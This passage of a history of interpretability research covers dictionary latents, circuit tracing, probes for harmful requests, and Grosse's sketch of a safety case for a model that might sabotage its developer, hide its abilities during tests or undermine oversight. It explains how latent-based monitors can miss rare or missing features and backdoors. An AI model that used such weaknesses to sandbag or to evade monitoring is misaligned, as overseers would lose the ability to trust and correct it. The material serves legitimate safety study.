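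Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle reflects a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions this by examining whether points that seem to lie between two days represent times between them. It uses about 50,000 excerpts from web text that end in a weekday, and replaces the final word with each of the seven days. If the context shifts all seven points together, a point can land between two days without representing a time between them. The paper favours separate spokes over a continuous ring. If that is right, a list of seven entries might describe the days well after all, though it would still have to account for the effect of context.

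### The structure of the data and the structure of the model

Lucius Bushnaq had earlier worried that a latent such as "giraffe" can describe the data without being something the network uses. In January 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where he worked, published a general version of this worry. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. An autoencoder trained on one layer is given only the activations, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of feature.

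The post gives several reasons why the features an autoencoder finds can differ from those the model uses. A model's inputs may follow a complicated pattern that the model never learned to use. Activations are transformed inputs, so the pattern can persist in them, and an autoencoder may find it. An autoencoder may also combine features that the model uses separately. If later layers read colour and shape separately, for example, it may still learn a single "blue square" feature because that gives a sparser description. Apollo Research doubted that adjusting the sparsity penalty would fix this, and researchers cannot tell from the activations alone which version the model uses.

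Computation also leaves by-products, which are directions in a layer's activations that the next layer doesn't use. Apollo Research's example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x², where the next layer uses only one of the ten independent directions. Similarly, two neurons can compute the absolute value of x if one outputs ReLU(x), the other outputs ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. An autoencoder would probably find two latents, "x is positive" and "x is negative". Both labels are correct and the reconstruction is perfect, but the next layer uses only the sum. A large model may compute tens of thousands of such functions in overlapping sets of neurons, which would make the unused directions hard to recognise.

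This objection concerns the first of the six premises of enumerative safety, that the network's computation consists of the features on the list. Finding the missing latents and correcting the bad labels would not answer it, because a complete and correctly labelled description of the activations could still list features other than the ones the network computes with.

In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, several readers thought the title was too strong. One argued that a model does not think in human concepts, so researchers have to translate. In this reader's view, "red square" and "red circle" together show the effect of "red", and knowing which concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing how it divides them up. A co-author of the post replied that the same defence would apply to neurons, which describe the activations perfectly,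 and that the whole task is to work out the model's own features from its later computations.

Another reader proposed testing a latent by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Templeton and colleagues had done this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply was that such tests provide some evidence, but a direction close to one of the model's features would pass them too. The author agreed that the examples were not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

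One commenter called enumeration itself naive because it ignores how features combine, and capable models are likely to rely on combinations. The commenter still thought latents could be useful as clues to the general patterns of reasoning that produce whole families of latents. A different commenter pointed out that a list of what a model contains does not easily show what it lacks. For example, a medical model with no feature for drug allergies could be dangerous even if none of its listed features were, and an auditor would notice the gap only by thinking to look for it.

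### Latents as tools, and newer designs

Latents may still be useful despite these results. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and choose whichever suits the task. If an auditor uses a latent to find a real fault, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced a different latent. Researchers also found the weekday circles using groups of latents, though no single latent represented the whole circle.

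A universal claim does not strictly need a unique list either. Six latents or nine can describe the coloured shapes, and a proof could use either set if it left no error and researchers knew how later layers used its entries. Existing dictionaries meet neither condition. Their disagreements make this worse, because researchers have no agreed list for checking how much a particular dictionary has missed.

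Newer designs address some of the faults. "Matryoshka" autoencoders train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the more specific latents, so its general latents are less likely to miss cases that those latents would otherwise cover. To make dictionaries more consistent, other researchers trained two TopK autoencoders from different seeds and pushed them to agree, which Paulo and Belrose cite as an improvement. Agreement between two dictionaries could still reflect a pattern in the data that the model doesn't use.

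Apollo Research therefore favoured methods that use more information about the computation. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, crosscoders describe several layers at once, and end-to-end autoencoders take into account the effect on the model's output. Apollo Research thought these were steps in the right direction but doubted that the basic versions would solve all its examples. For instance, if a layer only rotates a pattern that the model does not use, a crosscoder will still find the pattern before and after the layer. Apollo Research was already trying the more radical approach of breaking down the weights themselves, without first looking for features in the activations.

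## November 2024: A safety case built on an incomplete catalogue

By November 2024, researchers knew that their dictionaries missed many of a model's features, and that a latent could stay inactive even when the concept it seemed to represent was present. That month, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, in which Roger Grosse described how a developer might still use such a dictionary to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard.

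Grosse imagined the developer, the model and the results of every experiment in his three sketches, and he assumed that the experiments would go well. He thought that none of the sketches fully succeeded, and offered them to get feedback and to help choose research directions. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, researchers who later had to write a safety case for a model in use changed their focus "quite dramatically", partly because they found out what interpretability evidence they had or could soon get.

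### A model that might sabotage its own tests

ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4. Anthropic's safety policy ties stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and it had not yet defined this level. It expected the level to cover models that could, for example, do AI research on their own or become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. With a weaker model, a developer can simply argue that it is not capable of causing a catastrophe. Grosse's developer cannot rule that out, and also cannot rule out that the model is able to sabotage the developer's work. The sketch covers three kinds of sabotage:

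- The model harms the organisation over many separate interactions, for example by adding subtle vulnerabilities to software or writing misleading summaries of experiments.
- It recognises when it is in a test, and hides its abilities or aims until deployment.
- It undermines oversight when the developer uses it to grade tests, label latents or monitor other models.

Good behaviour in testing proves little about a model like this, so the developer examines its internals. The main claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without activating latents that the developer monitors. A separate claim is that the model cannot behave differently in tests and in deployment without the developer detecting it.

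### Finding and monitoring the dangerous latents

The developer starts by training dictionaries on every layer of the model and listing human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker language model, which has shown no ability to sabotage, labels all the latents, and the developer selects those whose labels match the list. The developer also checks which latents activate when the model is told to misbehave or steered towards misbehaviour. People then examine the candidates and sort them into two groups. Grosse calls the latents features, though he does not claim that the model computes with them.

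| | Features of moderate concern | Features of high concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Deception | Intent to carry out a harmful plan |
| Activity in harmless use | Single activations mean little, but frequent ones may be a bad sign | Very rare |
| Response when active | Alert the user, and log the conversation if the user has agreed | End the session, and study it if privacy terms allow |

If features of high concern are active more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If the developer catches the model attempting an extremely harmful plan, it also stops using closely related models and makes the incident public.

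Monitoring does not show whether the model held back during tests, so the developer adds an experiment. The model takes the same test twice, told once that it is being tested before release and once that it is in an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, the developer increases the activation of latents that seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true, so that it acts as if it believed what it was told. A model that had been hiding its abilities should do better when it believes that nobody is watching. In Grosse's imagined results, the model does no better and never takes an opportunity to misbehave. He warned that the developer might not find latents close enough to "truth" for this to work, and that steering might produce such unusual activations that the model notices or behaves abnormally.

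To validate the monitoring, the developer uses three "model organisms", models deliberately made to misbehave. In the imagined results, some high-concern features are active in every instance of sabotage, and switching them off prevents it. The developer also plays a game much like the one Olah's team used in 2019. A red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific situation, and a blue team has to catch it using the whole procedure. The red team must explain how the fault could plausibly arise in training, since otherwise it could win by planting faults that would never occur. Grosse did not know what should count as winning. If the blue team loses one round, improves its methods and wins the rest, it may have learned to catch only the kinds of fault the red team knows how to make.

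Three model organisms are also a very small sample. One reader of the sketch estimated a roughly one in three chance that the monitoring would fail completely in real use, even after three successes. By a stricter standard, at 95% confidence, three successes out of three are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Even that figure assumes the three models are a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, but Grosse acknowledged that real misalignment might work differently from anything researchers had built.

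Another reader questioned the experiments that switch latents off, arguing that they show the latents contribute to sabotage only in the models tested. A different model could sabotage its developer through other features, or through something that features describe badly. A commenter in the same discussion partly defended the approach. The commenter would be over 80% confident that a feature would catch any given sabotage attempt in deployment if it was necessary for every instance of sabotage in diverse and realistic model organisms, and if researchers had not searched hard for one that fit those instances. The commenter estimated that this, together with a shutdown, would cut the risk at least fivefold, but thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature.

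The case also assumes that the model has not learned to evade measurement. The developer never uses the monitored latents in training, because doing so could teach the model to evade measurement.

### What happened to the claim of 2022

Elhage and colleagues had hoped to show, before anyone used a model, that certain types of circuit do not exist in it. The developer in Grosse's safety case could report only, after a successful deployment, that no feature it knew to be of high concern had been active more than a handful of times. This claim covers known features and recorded uses, not all features or all possible inputs.

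Olah had wanted worst-case claims instead of the averages usual in machine learning. The sketch partly returns to averages, because its developer promises to detect concerning reasoning "with high probability", and only if the reasoning occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.

A weaker claim is easier to support, because monitoring can work with imperfect latents. If a plan to sabotage a company takes 20 steps, and each step independently has a 20% chance of activating a monitored latent, the chance that at least one step activates one is about 99%. The calculation fails if the steps all depend on the same undiscovered feature, since the monitor would then miss all of them. It also provides little reassurance when a single action is enough to do the harm.

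The developer also does not need to know which units the model computes with. According to Grosse, it seems hard to show that a dictionary correctly describes a model's computations, or even that the model reasons with a discrete set of features. He noted that probes could replace latents in a broadly similar safety case. They could not have replaced the full list of features in enumerative safety, because that list was meant to reveal "unknown unknowns". The sketch's developer starts from a list of chosen concepts, and so already gives up much of the hope of finding them.

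Grosse still expected the method to work well in practice only if a consistent set of features or circuits explained most of the model's reasoning, and nobody knew how far this was true. He also expected particular trouble with features of high concern. A feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan should be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and it may be hard to tell this apart from the model having such a plan itself. Elhage and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by turning from features to the circuits those features take part in, and Grosse thought parts of his safety case might need the same approach.

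The rule for withdrawing the model allows very few false alarms. If a handful means five and people use the model a billion times, features of high concern can activate by mistake at most once per 200 million uses. If one request in a million asks for a villain's monologue and activates such a feature, there will be a thousand false alarms. The developer could count only strong activations, but would then miss real plans that activate the feature weakly.

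### Labelling a latent that is almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how the developer would find features of high concern. These features have to be almost completely inactive in harmless use, or the developer would soon have to withdraw the model, so the language model that labels the latents would have hardly any passages to base a label on.

In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues identified dead latents by checking whether each latent was active anywhere in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a billion has about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of that size. A working detector for harmful plans that was active this rarely would therefore most likely have been counted as dead, along with roughly 22 million other latents in their largest dictionary.

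The autoencoder may also never learn such a latent from ordinary use, so Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to look beyond it:

- Train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, and hope that the latents still work afterwards.
- Run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself, and collect the activations.
- Prompt the model to behave badly. This is probably not enough, since a developer does not want a model that takes catastrophic actions even when someone tells it to.
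- Steer the model towards bad behaviour, though it is unclear how to learn latents from a steered model and then apply them to the normal one.

Each of these depends on the latents generalizing to cases where the model chooses to do harm without anyone prompting or steering it. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Features of moderate concern are easier, because they also occur in harmless settings. A model may lie when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and a latent found there might also be active when the model assures a user that code with a hidden backdoor is safe, though the developer would still have to test this.

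Realistic model organisms would help, but Goldowsky-Dill expected researchers to struggle to build one that schemes realistically. They could instead wait for a real model to scheme against them and study that one, which he called a risky game.

The reply from the sketch's side accepted the problem, describing how to find features of high concern as an open question that might have no good answer. It suggested that a rule combining several features might work where no single feature did. The monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no feature for attributing the thoughts to a fictional character is active. This would remove many of the Voldemort alarms, but the monitor would also miss a model that planned something harmful while writing in a character's voice. The labelling problem would also remain, because the developer would still need examples of harmful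 intent to find the first feature.

Grosse also acknowledged that the weaker model writing the labels may not be able to interpret the most subtle latents. A stronger model might manage it, but if that model can undermine oversight, the developer needs a safety case for it first.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the developer overcomes all this and finds a reliable feature of high concern. Before release, it runs the model on a large sample of realistic uses, and the feature is never active. The sketch contains no calculation of what this would prove. If the feature is active in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing no activation in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so seeing no activations puts an upper bound of about 3/n on p, at 95% confidence.

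| Clean samples | Highest rate compatible with them | Activations this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 600 million | 5 in 1 billion | 5 |

A million clean samples still allow up to about 3,000 activations in a billion uses. To bring that limit down to a handful, say five, the developer would need about 600 million clean samples, so the test would be more than half as large as the deployment. Monitoring during deployment avoids this problem because the developer checks every use and does not have to extrapolate. But the developer can then respond only once the model is in use, and perhaps after the harm has begun.

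The limit of 3/n also holds only if the samples come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose the model manages the company's own computers in one real session in a thousand, but in none of the test sessions. If the feature is active in 1% of those real sessions, it will be active 10,000 times in a billion uses, even though it was never active in the test. A difference in length between test and real sessions could have a similar effect. Grosse warned that a model's representations might change over a long stretch of reasoning, until the model could plan strategically in ways that the learned latents no longer detect. Monitoring would not help then, because it relies on the same latents.

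It would not help with a missing feature either. If the model's harmful plans depend on a feature that the dictionary lacks, and activate none of the monitored latents, the record will be clean in testing and in deployment whatever the model does. More samples tighten the limit on how often the known latents are active, but they provide no information about the missing feature.

Grosse proposed a way to limit this risk. The developer first measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in one specific context. Grosse expected a deliberately designed backdoor to need fewer examples than any harmful tendency that arises naturally, so this number serves as a minimum for those tendencies. The developer then measures how many examples an autoencoder needs to learn a feature, and trains the dictionary on a random sample of the data large enough to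 include that many. For instance, if a backdoor takes at least 500 examples and an autoencoder needs 100, a random fifth of the data should contain about the 100 needed.

The size of the dictionary may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. If 500 examples are spread over 10 trillion tokens of training text, and each activates the backdoor's feature on one token, the feature is active once in 20 billion tokens. By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need roughly 20 billion working latents to have an even chance of capturing it, about 1,700 times as many as their largest dictionary had. This extrapolates the rule far beyond the data behind it, but Grosse also wrote that missing features seemed hard to deal with, especially for backdoors, and that ruling them out might take an unreasonable number of samples or features.

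## 2022 to 2025: From lists of features to explanations of behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had wanted to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, and Grosse thought that parts of his safety case might need circuits too. Even a perfect list of features would not describe these circuits, because it would not explain what the features do together. From 2022, researchers tried to explain whole behaviours of language models, first in terms of attention heads and later in terms of latents.

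### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes text such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and taking the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. They call these heads a circuit, although its parts are whole heads rather than features.

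They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal that one head sends to another with the signal it would send in a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for the heads where this damaged the answer most. Most of the work falls to these groups:

- Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
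- Name mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes two heads that lower the score of the right name, perhaps to make the model's mistakes less costly.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues removed the relevant information from all the heads outside the circuit, 87% of this difference remained. But a simpler circuit with fewer heads preserved about as much, so preserving most of the difference does not show that a circuit is complete.

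They therefore tried a harder test, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. They did for random selections of heads, but a deliberate search found selections where the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original effect. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Their explanation left out the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

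Comparing the scores of two names is also a narrow test, because the model might score some other word above both. GPT-2 small scores the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which audits the same task with sparse features, reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts.

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design sentences that should make the circuit fail. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. On these sentences, however, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". This never happens in the 15 sentence templates behind the explanation, and they did not fully understand what the model does in that case.

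### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name mover heads at once. The difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name mover heads" and suspected that they were produced by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

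McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with output from other prompts, much as in causal scrubbing. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

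Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several models read ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but partial, and it varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. They identified two causes that a little arithmetic makes clear:

- Erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If researchers remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3.
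- Rescaling. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and the scale rises by 2% without that head. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of self-repair to rescaling, a side effect of the arithmetic that needs no backup mechanism. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of forcing a network into states that no input would produce.

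They thought most research on circuits could tolerate this, because researchers usually only want to know whether a head matters at all, and removing it still has a visible effect when other components only partly compensate. It is a bigger problem for an auditor who needs to show that something plays no part. If switching off a latent for deception leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the latent may be irrelevant, or other latents may have replaced it. Backups are also easy to miss in a model that is running normally, since they contribute little until something else fails. A developer who disabled a dangerous circuit would also have to look for its backups.

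### Replacing a model's neurons

Attention heads are large units, and each does many unrelated jobs on different texts. Latents are more specific, but a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the model. To connect a latent in one layer to a latent in the next, researchers still have to trace its effect through an MLP with thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this produces circuits that are either unmanageably large or fail to separate what is true of one input from what is true of all inputs.

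They used transcoders instead. A transcoder has an encoder, latents and a dictionary like an autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output. Its reconstruction error is therefore ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖², and once trained it can replace the MLP. If one latent writes the direction d and a later latent reads with the encoder weights w, the direct connection between them has strength w · d on every input. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

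In March 2025, Anthropic extended the method to all of a model's layers at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders had up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

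A replacement model substitutes these reconstructions for every MLP and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two models probably agree more often on ordinary text. But if they agreed on each token half the time, independently of the other tokens, they would produce the same ten-token answer only about once in a thousand attempts.

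To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed correction at each point. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way, because the corrections guarantee it.

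### Drawing a graph for one prompt

With so much held fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum, and an attribution graph shows what goes into it. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the most likely outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. An arrow's strength is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a latent with activity 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them back further.

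Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. If node A supplies 60% of the input to node B, and B supplies half of the input to the output, A has an influence of 0.3 through B. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves around one node in ten and one arrow in 500.

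The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes. People read the latents, group those with similar roles, and draw a diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of their graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The model does not carry a one, as people learn to do at school. Several calculations run side by side:

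1. Some latents respond to the last digits. They feed a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which in turn feeds latents for sums that end in 5.
2. Other latents respond to the approximate size of the numbers, such as "about 30", and lead to latents for a sum of about 92.
3. In the last layers, the model combines the two. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To check this, the researchers reversed groups of latents, giving each the opposite of its normal value. Reversing the latents for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last digit but hardly affected the estimate of size, and the model answered 98. Reversing the latents for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit. The separate paths therefore exist in Claude as well as in the graph. The details are less certain, because 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but reversing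 the latents for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

Addition also made it possible to check the labels. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could see exactly when each latent was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled the latent for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", which would also include 7 plus 8. They asked how much worse such errors must be for the dozens of latents related to refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

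### Where the graphs fail

Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing* describes several kinds of failure.

The most serious limitation is that a graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that was active on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the researchers had frozen.

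Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even though a latent's inactivity can matter. In Claude, latents for well-known people suppress the latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, researchers have to know why these "can't answer" latents were inactive, but the graph does not include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor would have to guess the right comparison, with tens of millions of inactive latents to consider.

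Error nodes were especially common when the prompt was a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Claude refused the request, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Attackers are likely to write unusual prompts like this one.

Finally, the local replacement model may reach the right answer through a different mechanism from the original model's. When the researchers changed a latent in both models, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and larger dictionaries did not help.

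### From one prompt to every prompt

Even if these problems were solved, each graph would apply only to its own prompt, with that prompt's attention patterns and active latents. An auditor who had perfect graphs for 1,000 prompts, and found no path from harmful intent to the output in any of them, would know little more about unexamined prompts than after 1,000 clean test runs. The graphs would give better evidence about the runs they covered, since they might reveal a bad motive behind a harmless answer.

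Graphs for similar prompts may not even share the same latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. In larger dictionaries, each latent was active on fewer of the prompts. An auditor who understood the mechanism on one prompt might not recognise it on another.

The fixed connections between latents look more promising, because they are the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues write that the "North Star" of circuit research is a description with parts and connections that hold everywhere, and that their graphs fall short of it. They came close with addition, where most of the connections made sense when they considered only the latents active on addition problems.

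Most connections across the whole model were hard to interpret. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so interference connects almost any two of them to some degree, even if they are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many of the strongest positive connections in the 18-layer model joined latents that were never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the effect of this interference by giving more weight to connections between latents that are often active together.

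Filtering connections by data is reasonable for describing how a model usually works, but it undermines a universal claim because the conclusion again depends on which inputs auditors sampled. A connection that did nothing in 150 million tokens could still matter on an input that activates both latents, and an attacker could search for such an input. The filter also tends to discard inhibitory connections, because when one latent reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together. Without the filter, auditors would face about 450 trillion pairs among 30 million latents.

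### Features spread across layers

Cross-layer transcoders are partly a response to cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. Single-layer dictionaries can then list the same feature repeatedly. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model has to name the country Copenhagen is in. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. With the cross-layer transcoder, latents in the first layer replaced the whole chain.

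The shorter graph is easier to read, and one missing link no longer breaks it, but it may be less accurate. In the longer graph, the latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark latents kept reinforcing each other. The shorter graph cannot show this. If the model really works that way, the cross-layer transcoder has simplified the explanation by describing a different mechanism.

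Layers can also partly cancel what earlier layers add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's contribution to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution pointed partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This happens while the models run normally, unlike self-repair, which researchers see when they remove part of a model. The effect is absent at the start of training and develops gradually.

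Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. In an invented example, one layer adds "Copenhagen" and "Stockholm" at strength 1 each, and the next adds another 0.5 of "Copenhagen" and removes "Stockholm". A dictionary trained between the two would correctly list Stockholm as active, although only the second layer can use it. An auditor who found a latent for deception in this position would need to check whether the next layer removes it. Patrawala and colleagues think this favours transcoders, particularly those that span neighbouring layers, over autoencoders.

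### Circuit tracing after March 2025

Anthropic open-sourced its circuit-tracing tools and applied them to two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published replications and extensions of the work. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar circuits in other language models. Other researchers trained models with few connections from the start to make their circuits easier to read.

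Some researchers also tried to have AI agents do the analysis, but the agents' work is difficult to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and specific head numbers. GPT-5 credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent that finds this circuit may be recalling the literature, so its success is weak evidence that it could explain a behaviour nobody has studied.

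### Reasoning, conversations and tools

All these explanations concern short texts. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation even on simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. An attribution graph explains one token, so explaining every token in a 5,000-token chain of reasoning would take 5,000 graphs. At three hours per graph, a person would need 15,000 hours, or about eight working years, to understand them all. Most of the tokens would be uninteresting, but an auditor would need some way to identify the ones worth studying.

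Sampling makes this worse because a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, and that token then becomes part of its next input. If a chain of reasoning contains 50 points where two continuations are about equally likely, the same question can lead to around 10^15 different chains. A full explanation of one chain would not cover the others, and a chain that leads to a harmful plan might appear only once in many attempts.

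When a model works over several turns and calls tools, part of the process also takes place outside the network. An agent may write a note to a file, run a program, read a web page and return to the note later. The weights do not contain the page or the program's output, so researchers cannot explain the agent's behaviour from the weights alone. Segerie had raised a similar objection in 2023, using the example of a model that follows instructions in a book.

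A proof that no input can make the model write a certain kind of token would hold for a conversation of any length, because the same weights produce every token. But harm can also come from a combination of steps. An agent might read a file of passwords because a user asked it to fix a login problem, and later send a colleague a log that includes them. Each step could have an innocent explanation, so an auditor would have to explain how the steps are connected to tell whether the leak was accidental or planned.

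## March to December 2025: Google DeepMind drops full reverse-engineering as its goal

By early 2025, researchers had good evidence that their dictionaries of latents were incomplete, but even incomplete dictionaries might be useful. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything simpler methods could not. The team published mostly negative results in March 2025. In December, it announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely.

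### Detecting harmful requests

For the March post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that other people cared about and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful user requests, including those that come with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. A prompt still counts as harmful if the jailbreak works and the model helps.

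They compared two kinds of probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. If x is the layer's activations and fᵢ is the strength of a latent, the scores are:

- linear probe: v · x + b
- sparse probe with k latents: a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ + b

Both probes get their weights from labelled examples and classify a prompt as harmful if its score is high enough. The linear probe can use every number in x, whereas the sparse probe can use only its k latents.

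The training set had 4,046 prompts from a collection of dangerous requests and a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks. They also put dangerous text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, which is the more important test because users keep inventing jailbreaks.

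Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probes to do better on the new prompts. A linear probe can learn any pattern that separates the two groups in training, including accidental ones. In an early version of the data, for example, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned that a question mark means no harm. A probe limited to a few latents for things like danger and violence seemed less likely to make this mistake. The results went the other way:

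| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Best single latent | Much worse; could not fit the training set | Worse, though close in some cases after extra training |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

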